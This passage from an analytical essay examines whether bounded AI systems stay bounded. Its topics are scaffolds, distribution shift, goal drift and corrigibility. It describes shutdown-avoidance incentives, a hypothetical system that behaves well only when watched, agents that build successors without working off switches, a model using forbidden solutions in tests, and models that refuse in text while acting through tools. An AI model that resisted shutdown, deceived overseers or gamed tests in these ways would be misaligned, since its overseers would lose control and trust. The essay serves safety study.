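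Scaffolds can also produce results outside benchmarks. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber espionage campaign.

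Scaffolds change much faster than models. Daniel Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026) reports that Codex CLI had 518 releases in 293 days, or about 12 a week. Most of these were probably minor, but if a tester takes a week to evaluate the agent, the results will be for a version that users have already replaced.

### New data, machines and other agents

Asset gain is the hardest kind to measure because people who hold secret data rarely let outsiders test with it. A government might give a model its files on undisclosed software flaws or enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialized data sets can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues' figures only loosely support this. Carefully cleaning scientific training data improved performance on mathematics as much as increasing training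 compute more than 67-fold. The equivalent increase exceeded 2,000-fold only when the model also produced many answers and submitted the most common one. None of that data was secret, and the model had to train on it.

A model with frozen weights can still use new data by reading it, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. If the laboratory assistant's owners connect it to a private database of toxic compounds, its lack of knowledge about them no longer limits it. The change might look like routine office work rather than a modification to an AI system.

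Besides any gains from continual learning, Goemans and colleagues expect two other non-model gains to become more important. The first is embodiment, which means connecting a model to sensors and machinery. A language model that can describe a chemical synthesis could carry one out if it controlled the equipment, and its factual errors could then cause physical accidents.

Diffusion here means the combined effect of many widely used AI systems that interact. A group of agents may be able to do things that no single agent can, and testing one agent will not reveal this. But a group's abilities are not simply the sum of its members' abilities. Anthropic had swarms of agents spend 12 hours building text-based fantasy games, and reports that coordination becomes much harder when the agents depend on one another's work.

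### Why tests give a minimum

Elicitation means trying different instructions, tools, scaffolds and budgets to find the most that a model can do. A model that completes a dangerous task in one set-up has shown that it can, but a model that fails in every set-up testers try may still succeed in one they haven't tried.

Testers' best estimate of what a model can do is the highest capability they found in any set-up they tried before release. After release, users add new set-ups, and one of these may reveal a higher capability. A worse result in a new set-up doesn't lower the estimate, because the model can still do what it did in the old ones. As long as the old set-ups stay available, the known capability of a fixed model can therefore rise but not fall.

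Test scores can be too high, however. In an earlier version of their benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut. A high score on such tasks is not a reliable minimum for the skill they are supposed to measure.

Anthropic met the problem of elicitation when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculation on a chip. The company estimated how long a human expert would need for each level of improvement, and tried the model in two scaffolds:

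| Result | Speedup | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Model's best result, standard scaffold | 190 times | just under 8 hours |
| Reference level | 200 times | 8 hours |
| Reference level | 300 times | 40 hours |
| Model's best result, experimental scaffold | 427 times | over 40 hours |

If Anthropic had used only the standard scaffold, it would have concluded that the model fell short of a day's expert work on this task. With the experimental scaffold, the same model exceeded a full working week of expert work. Its speedup was also slightly higher than the 399 times that *Claude Opus 4.6*, a digest of Anthropic's documents, gives for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and better model.

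No official decision depended on the 300-fold level. The formal pass mark was 100, and the model's average result exceeded it even in the standard scaffold. The two speedups are best results, not typical ones, and Anthropic found that the model had used forbidden solutions in parts of a kernel test. Still, Anthropic inferred "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling" and wrote that it was unclear how far the model was below the company's threshold for automating AI research.

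Most of the automated tests had become too easy to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether three months of work on scaffolds and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted those last five, who had misunderstood the threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported the result as none out of 16. It was sensible to ask about future scaffolds, but following up only on the worrying answers could only lower the count.

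### Does the base model still set the limit?

There is good evidence that many scaffolds add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds on long software tasks. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in about half of the samples (50.7 percent). GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

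*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that changing the scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 percentage points, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task. In *AgencyBench* (2026), changing the scaffold improved GPT-5.2's score by 1.3 percent and the score of GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, by 10.6 percent.

Most of these comparisons are between two competent scaffolds. They suggest that once a model has a decent scaffold for software work, a more specialized one adds little. They do not show how much the first decent scaffold added, or whether specialization also adds little on tasks where developers have spent less effort. The difference between a poor scaffold and a good one can be very large, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, and a tester working in an unfamiliar field may not know whether their scaffold is poor or good.

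Goemans and colleagues accept that most systems built on leading models do not extend what AI can do, and that impressive ones such as Big Sleep depended on a strong model. But they argue that improvements outside the model still let more people do something dangerous, even if the best possible system gets no better. They want to keep rules for models and add others.

This reply concerns the world as a whole. The comparison with the best AI available hardly matters to the owner of a single bounded system. If extra computing raises a small model to the level of last year's leading model, the state of the art has not advanced, but the small model may have risen above its own safe band.

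How much a scaffold can add also depends on the strength of the base model. Davidson and colleagues found that enhancements often work only once a model is large enough, and Goemans and colleagues expect complex scaffolds to gain more from better models. A scaffold that did nothing for the laboratory assistant's old model might make a new model much more capable, so the owners would need to test the new model with the scaffolds they had already dismissed.

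## What happens when the setting changes?

A system's limits can stop holding even if its owner freezes its weights, tools and computing budget, because those limits also depend on where the system works, who uses it and what inputs it receives. The laboratory assistant is safe partly because its building stores no dangerous pathogens and its reviewers understand chemistry. Both facts can change without any change to the assistant.

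### A rocket with another rocket's software

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a navigation unit whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. To save computing time, they protected only four, because they judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, and the number overflowed.

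The unit then shut down, as its specification required. A backup unit with identical hardware and software had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. The Inquiry Board found that such a test would have exposed the fault.

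The margin was real, but engineers had calculated it for a different rocket. An AI system's margin can also stop holding when the setting changes. The accident also shows that a system can fail completely in a new setting and still be bounded. The self-destruct system worked as designed, and the debris fell on about 12 square kilometers of swamp and savanna near the launch pad.

### Distribution shift

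In machine learning, a distribution is the kinds of input a system receives and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in use. Suppose the laboratory assistant mishandles 0.1 percent of ordinary requests and 30 percent of requests about radioactive compounds. If one test request in a thousand concerns such compounds, the measured failure rate is about 0.13 percent. If the assistant then moves to a laboratory where half of the requests concern them, the rate rises to about 15 percent, even though the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before.

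Training can also leave open how a system will behave on inputs it wasn't trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of a network that perform equally well on the training data but behave differently on other kinds of input. Which version training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, and a test that resembles the training data would not reveal which one it produced.

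### The right skills and the wrong goal

A system in a new setting may stop working, or it may keep its skills but use them for something its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. The same team trained the agent described earlier that kept collecting keys it didn't need.

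The rewards in these experiments were correct. But reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That fix requires designers to know in advance which feature of the setting will change.

A competent system with the wrong goal can do more harm than a broken one. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and scored worse than if it had done nothing, because it kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them.

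*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves generally that when training cannot distinguish between two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in a different setting. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and the early experiments don't either, because researchers designed many of them to produce the failure.

More recent work suggests that an agent's behavior in new settings is consistent but hard to guess. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. Most were then trained on a second target. When each agent was given pairs of objects to choose between, scores fitted to some of its choices predicted which object it would favor in other pairs about 90 percent of the time, so the agents had fairly consistent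 preferences that nobody had trained. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result.

Shape usually mattered more than color to these agents. Color mattered more in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. So an owner who knows only what the last stage of training rewarded has little basis for predicting what a system will pursue in a new setting. Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences well from the full training history, but only in simple mazes.

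A wrong goal doesn't give a system new skills. But if the laboratory assistant is safe because it learned to wait for approval, it may have learned to wait only in situations like those in its training.

### Language models outside the chat window

Language models can misgeneralize from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten example dialogues, each with questions about the values of two unknown quantities, followed by a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, which has no unknowns, Gopher output the question "What's 6?"

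That mistake is harmless, but in several later experiments a model's caution carried over to a new setting less well than its usefulness. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tested models on requests converted to another form with the same meaning. Scores on useful tasks changed by at most four percentage points, while safety failures rose substantially. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it worked as an agent.

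A model's words and actions can even conflict within one response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models tools in fields such as pharmacy, finance and law. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool. A reviewer who read only the text would miss these cases. There were 219 of them even when the instructions stressed safety. That is a rate of a little under 4 percent, if the experiment's 17,420 results were split equally among its three kinds of instructions.

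An agent's safety also depends on when a request comes in a conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were least safe at the start, and that safety improved by 9 to 52 percent across seven models after they had done some ordinary tasks. Long use therefore doesn't always make an agent less safe, and a test that begins with warm-up tasks may overstate how safe an agent is when it starts.

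### Goal drift

An agent's setting changes at every step of a long task because its record of messages and actions becomes part of its input. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. It is hard to notice because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, it emerges from actions that each look plausible.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails favoring the other goal. None of the messages directly told it to change goals. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that the agent spends in line with its goal. If that share is 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is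 0.2.

The study tested two Claude 3.5 models and two GPT-4o models. With a plainly stated goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models drifted most from the profit goal, each scoring above 0.9. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

That instruction was not enough when the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest condition, however, it kept a few stocks it should have sold. All the models drifted more by failing to undo old decisions than by making new bad ones.

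Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with seven newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. They also gave these models GPT-4o mini's record of a partly completed task and had them take over. In further tests, set in an emergency room, the agent had to rank insured patients first while messages and patient deaths pushed it to rank by medical need.

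| Setting | What came before | Newer models that stayed with or returned to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | 30 quarters of pressure on the model itself | All seven, apart from minor fluctuations |
| Trading | GPT-4o mini drifting under pressure | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Trading | GPT-4o mini after 32 quarters of a temporary goal | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 |
| Emergency room | GPT-4o mini under pressure | All but Qwen3-235B |
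| Emergency room | GPT-4o mini after a temporary goal | All but Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |

A model that resists pressure can therefore still pick up drift from another agent's record. How often this happens in practice is less clear. In the second test, every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run, which the researchers had picked because it showed drift. The trading tests used ten random variations and the emergency room tests only five, and results varied widely between runs. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

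Some of the measured drift was probably misunderstanding of the instructions. GPT-5-mini fell short of the goal until its instructions stated explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. How well a model followed its original instructions was also a poor predictor of whether it would inherit drift. When a user's message contradicted those instructions, Qwen3-235B stuck to them more reliably than most of the other models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

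A model's own record can also keep it pursuing an old goal. Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. An owner who changes the laboratory assistant's instructions halfway through a project should therefore check that its behavior changes too.

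### Drifting or losing track?

An agent may also go wrong in a long task because it has lost track of what it was doing, without favoring another goal. Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone caused drift by replacing the temporary-goal phase with filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply in almost every case. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose as the text accumulated. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior. The evidence is only suggestive, as they acknowledge. An agent that copies random text stops trading properly, which raises its drift score even though it has not adopted another goal.

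*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examines how a model can lose track of a task even when it has no competing goal. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time, adding two numbers from each and keeping a running count. Without added text, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were affected much less, if at all. In another test, Serval secretly added 10 to the model's recorded count. The model continued from the false number in all 20 runs, but repeated reminders of the true count corrected it within two steps.

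The false count persisted much as inherited drift does, because in both cases the model continued from what was in its record. An assistant that has lost count might repeat or skip an experiment, but one that has drifted toward pleasing its funders would make many errors in the same direction, and these could add up.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tries to separate the two by removing parts of a game-playing agent. Without its stored plan, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step, but it did not aim at the wrong objects. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent was scored against a plan it could no longer see and would be expected to depart from it. Ordinary program code also prevented most aiming errors, and the agent completed no level in 52 runs.

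### Skills that lead to new settings

An AI system can also enter a new setting by gaining a new ability. *Can We Align a Self-Improving AGI?*, a 2022 essay, compares such a system to a son leaving for university. His father knows him well at home, thinks he is unlikely to get into trouble there, and infers the same about university. But neither of them can know what university will be like until the son goes. Similarly, an AI system that learns to break encryption gains access to parts of the internet that neither it nor its makers could examine beforehand. Even if its makers tested it thoroughly everywhere they could reach, they may have no basis for predicting what it will do there.

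Shah and colleagues produced a small version of this problem. Their agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned restraint. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back after the last one was gone, the agent cut them all down and could not learn from the mistake.

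The argument shows that the risk is unknown, not that it is high. The essay's example is a student who murdered his parents, but most students do nothing like this. The strength of the argument also depends on the range of situations a system can encounter. A chess program that improves will reach stronger positions, but it still only plays chess. The laboratory assistant could become good enough to propose experiments unlike any its reviewers have seen, even if it never leaves the building. Mateusz's internal and external causes therefore cannot be cleanly separated, because learning inside the system can create the new context outside it.

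### Moving a system to another job

Owners also change the setting on purpose. A company that has paid for one bounded system will want to use it elsewhere, and Mateusz leaves open how to do this without losing the bounds. This is difficult because the proposal gives each domain its own list of required and forbidden abilities, and the lists conflict. The programming agent needs engineering skills that the laboratory assistant must not have. An AI surgeon should know only what is relevant to surgery and medicine, and must not understand its simulated patient well enough to exploit flaws in the simulation.

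Suppose a hospital adopts the laboratory assistant to recommend treatments. Its skills stay the same, but it loses most of its safeguards. In the laboratory, a reviewer read every experiment before it ran, and a promising compound went through years of trials before it reached the public. In the hospital, a busy doctor may act on a recommendation within minutes. The assistant's poor understanding of people, which made it safer in the laboratory, now makes it likely to misread patients.

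Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that an agent's action is harmful when it exceeds the authority its user granted, and that the text the model sees does not contain this information. For example, deleting a database is routine maintenance if the user authorized it and sabotage if they didn't. If they are right, an agent's weights alone cannot keep it safe when it moves to a new job, because each new owner grants different authority. They may overstate the point, since an owner can write the permissions into the agent's instructions, but someone has to remember to do so.

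### Many copies of one system

Developers usually test one copy of a system, but a successful product may have millions. If two different navigation units failed independently, each on one flight in 1,000, both would fail on about one flight in a million. Ariane 5's two units had the same flaw, so the backup added no protection against it. Copies of one AI model also share their flaws, so using one copy to check another may help less than it seems to.

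Copies of a system can also cause harm together that none could cause alone. Suppose a hundred funds use the same trading agent, and each copy is allowed to sell only a modest amount in a day. When alarming news arrives, all the copies sell. The price falls, and because the fall is also alarming news, they sell again. Each copy stays within its limit, but whoever set the limit assumed that the other traders would not all react in the same way.

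Shah and colleagues describe how such failures might spread more widely. AI systems are trained under conditions that rarely change, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. If one of these conditions changes, a few systems may fail. Their failures would make the world even less like the training data, causing other systems to fail. This scenario is hypothetical, and there is little evidence for it. The inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found makes the spread from one system to another more plausible, since agents that pass work to one another could also pass on a departure from the goal.

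### When does a new setting permit a catastrophe?

A change of setting can lead to catastrophe only if the system is able to cause one in the new setting. An agent that loses count, drifts toward the wrong stocks or runs past a coin makes errors that can be expensive or even fatal, but these errors do not give it the skills to cause a catastrophe.

Moving a system to a new setting can make its existing skills sufficient to cause a catastrophe, as might happen if the laboratory assistant were moved to a building that stores pathogens. For the systems in use today, this seems a more likely route to catastrophe than a strange new goal, because an owner only has to move a system without reassessing it. Running many copies of a system could have a similar effect if they control something many people depend on, such as electricity or payments.

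Wrong goals matter most for systems that already have dangerous abilities and hold back because of their training. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system whose makers wanted it to write good code, but which learned to get people to click "merge" on its code. For a long time, writing good code is the best way to get clicks. Later the system understands the world well enough to break into other computers, copy itself, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. By the time it acts, it is well outside the safe band, and its mistaken goal determines what it does. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

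They also describe a system that has a different goal from the one its makers intended, and behaves well because it predicts they would otherwise shut it down. In training, it acts exactly like a system with the right goal. For this system, the relevant change of setting is a lapse in supervision, so tests would not reveal how it will behave unsupervised if it can detect that people are watching.

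## Does the power to stop a system last?

A system that behaves well only under supervision is safe for as long as the supervision lasts. Supervision can weaken without anyone deciding to end it, and without the system gaining any skill. Weaker supervision alone can take a system in the upper part of the safe band out of bounds.

### How stopping gets harder

People can stop a harmful process in time only if

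*t*_notice + *t*_decide + *t*_stop < *t*_harm.

The left side adds up the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the system. The right side is the time the process takes to do unacceptable damage. Suppose a faulty experiment in the laboratory becomes dangerous after three hours. The staff need an hour to notice the fault, half an hour to agree on a response and a few minutes to cut the power, so they have more than an hour to spare. If new equipment runs the same experiment ten times as fast, it becomes dangerous after 18 minutes. The staff would then act far too late, even though the assistant is no more capable at chemistry than before.

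People take longer to decide to shut down a system they depend on. A hospital that has let go of the staff who used to do a system's work will hesitate to switch the system off, because that would now harm patients too. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may have trouble judging whether a system should be shut down, and that even when they can judge, its benefits may tempt them to leave it running.

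An off switch prevents less harm as a system takes more actions that cannot be undone. If the assistant's owners gradually let it order materials and send samples to partners, cutting the power will still stop a synthesis, but it will not bring back a compound that has already been shipped.

A system is also harder to stop once it has been copied, because a stop command has to reach every copy. If an owner has a 99 percent chance of halting each copy, independently of the others, the chance of halting all of 100 copies is about 37 percent (0.99 to the hundredth power). If the developer has published the weights, it cannot halt the copies other people run.

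### Learning from interruptions

An agent that keeps learning may also learn to avoid situations in which people stop it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors, which gives it no reward. The interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though it has no aversion to the shutdown itself.

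Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Many simple agents keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the agent moves this estimate toward a target made up of the reward *r* it has just received and the discounted value of what comes next. Two standard methods use different targets:

| Method | Target | What the agent assumes about its next action |
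|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | It will take the best one |
| Sarsa | *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | It will take the one it actually takes, even if an operator forces it to |

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a period in which the operator chooses the agent's actions. They prove that Q-learning ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, whereas Sarsa may not. In their counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can get a reward of 1 per step from work that operators may interrupt or 0.9 from work they never interrupt. The first is worth 2 in total without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if attempts to interrupt succeed at least half the time. The second is worth 1.8, so Sarsa chooses it and operators never interrupt the agent. A small change fixes Sarsa by having the agent update its estimate during an interruption with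 the action it would have chosen itself.

These proofs assume that the agent can always get back to any situation it has left, so they don't cover irreversible mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong drop this assumption for an idealized agent that no real computer could run, and prove a weaker guarantee. They also let the stop command fail sometimes, because constant interruptions could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn its task. For the idealized agent, the chance that a command takes effect at step *t* is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). This chance reaches 90 percent after about 22,000 steps and 95 percent only after about 485 million. It can rise much faster for Q-learning, but the owner of a dangerous system wants the command to work every time from the first day.

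Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. An agent that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them, so the robot will keep going out in the rain and someone will have to keep bringing it back.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

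Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to keep its off switch rather than just ignore it. In their game, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If the person always judges correctly, the machine never loses by waiting, because the person will allow a good action and stop a harmful one.

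The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +2 with probability *p* and −2 otherwise, and the person judges it wrongly 5 percent of the time. Acting at once is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.95 × 2*p* − 0.05 × 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 0.1.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good (*p*) | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
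|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.96 |

In this example, a machine that starts out 50 percent sure it is right has a strong reason to defer to the person. It stops deferring once it estimates that it is less likely to be wrong than the person is, and by the time it has learned enough to be 99 percent sure, it no longer has a reason to wait.

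The person benefits from the machine's confidence when it is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a machine that is 99 percent sure and mistaken will reject the correction it needs.

The reason to wait can also disappear if reviewers start making more mistakes. At a confidence of 0.9, waiting is slightly better than acting when reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time. If overwork raises their error rate to 20 percent, the value of waiting falls to 1.4, while the value of acting stays at 1.6. The assistant could therefore stop deferring to the laboratory's reviewers if it noticed that tiredness was making them less reliable.

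Higher stakes, by contrast, give the machine reason to defer for longer. If a bad action did 200 units of harm instead of 2, the machine should keep deferring until it put the probability that the action was good at about 99.95 percent. Deference of this kind should therefore last longest where a catastrophe is possible, but only if the machine has an accurate estimate of how bad the outcome could be.

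Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the value of an action form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²*R* − |μ|*C*,

where *R* measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's true value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Learning shrinks σ², and with it the only term that favours waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

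A designer could keep the machine artificially unsure, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also makes the person's decision the machine's only source of information about what people want. A real system can learn this from many other sources, and the more it learns from them, the less it needs the person's decision.

### Passing the switch on

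A system that modifies itself or builds other systems has to keep the shutdown button working in all of them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for an agent with such a button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not prevent people from pressing it, and should not cause them to press it. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

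Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not meet these requirements. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent will try to get them to press it. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method that makes the agent indifferent. Let *U*_N be its normal utility function and *U*_S one that rewards a safe shutdown. The agent maximizes *U*_N if nobody presses the button, and *U*_S + *f* if somebody does, where

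*f* = E[*U*_N if nobody presses] − E[*U*_S if somebody presses].

The correction *f* makes the agent value receiving a shutdown command and not receiving one equally in advance. The agent shuts down on command and will not give up anything to make the command more or less likely.

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the switch working in other systems it builds. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. Making the machines obey the button would lower the agent's normal utility by 0.01, and leaving this out would lower *U*_S by 1,000 if someone pressed the button. If the agent leaves it out, *f* rises by 1,000.01 to keep the two cases equal. The agent then comes out 0.01 ahead whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gives the machines no stop command. A laboratory assistant built this way could obey its own switch while filling the building with equipment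 that doesn't. The same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

Indifference can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown, because it plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and none for tails, an average of 5. If it arranges to be shut down after tails, its calculation includes only heads, so it expects 10.

Soares and colleagues considered the shutdown button problem unsolved. An agent told to preserve the button above all else might use enormous resources checking again and again that the button still worked. They also did not trust penalties for deception or for disabling the button, because an agent with a reason to resist would look for something the penalties did not cover. They thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search at all.

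### Does corrigibility repair itself?

Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, is more optimistic. He considers an agent that acts on its overseer's present preferences, including the preference for being able to correct it. Such an agent may misunderstand the overseer in many ways, but it knows that the overseer would want the misunderstandings fixed. So when it builds a successor, it tries to make one that understands the overseer better. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path.

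If he is right, corrigibility could provide the regular correction that the self-modifying agents of Tětek and colleagues lack. Suppose, for example, that each new version of a system adds 1 unit of error and removes half of the error it inherited. The total error never rises above 2 units. Without that correction, it would reach 50 units after 50 versions.

This works only for errors that someone can detect. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks, but they cannot learn there how the hull will hold up in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To predict that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and developers have no such theory for AI systems. Even an honest system cannot fill the gap, because it too has to guess how it will change. In the invented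 example, suppose that a tenth of each version's new error is invisible and never repaired. After 50 versions, the visible error is still below 2 units, but the invisible error has reached 5.

The essay says that better tools for finding errors would help, but that the benefit would level off once developers had fixed the obvious problems. It concludes that the whole approach is almost certain to fail. That conclusion rests on the author's rough estimate of how many hidden faults could survive testing, which the essay acknowledges is easy to bias. The essay is also about systems that do research and redesign themselves, and a bounded system in a narrow domain should face fewer such problems.

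Some errors may also lead a system to resist correction. An assistant that has come to care about finishing its current drug trial might accept every correction except one that would cancel the trial. Christiano himself warns that corrigibility learned from examples can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes could move an agent outside the range in which its errors tend to get corrected.

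Max Harms, another researcher who expects nearly corrigible systems to help their makers correct them, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. That would remove competing goals that might give it a reason to resist correction. According to Wilbin, who interviewed him, Harms says there has been essentially no empirical work on the idea. Both sides of the disagreement therefore still rely on arguments, with hardly any experiments to support them.

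### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate goals in strict order:

1. wait for human approval;
2. keep the off switch within people's reach;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid actions with large or irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

Each goal has a numerical weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. In the off-switch example, the machine that was 99 percent sure would gain 0.08 by acting without permission. Nayebi's agent would lose far more than that by not waiting. Because waiting ranks first, the agent keeps waiting however much it learns. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an agent which maximizes these goals exactly will always wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone.

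Real agents learn their goals imperfectly and make many decisions. For these, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary for a general audience, describes this limit as growing linearly rather than exponentially. It is linear in the size of the errors, but exponential in the number of rounds, since it contains the factor

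1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)

for *T* rounds. The theorem's other conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so each further round multiplies the last term by more than nine. With γ at 0.1, a limit of one in a million for one round becomes about 1 percent for five rounds and 11 percent for six. At seven rounds it passes 100 percent and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem does not establish that for an assistant that works for months.

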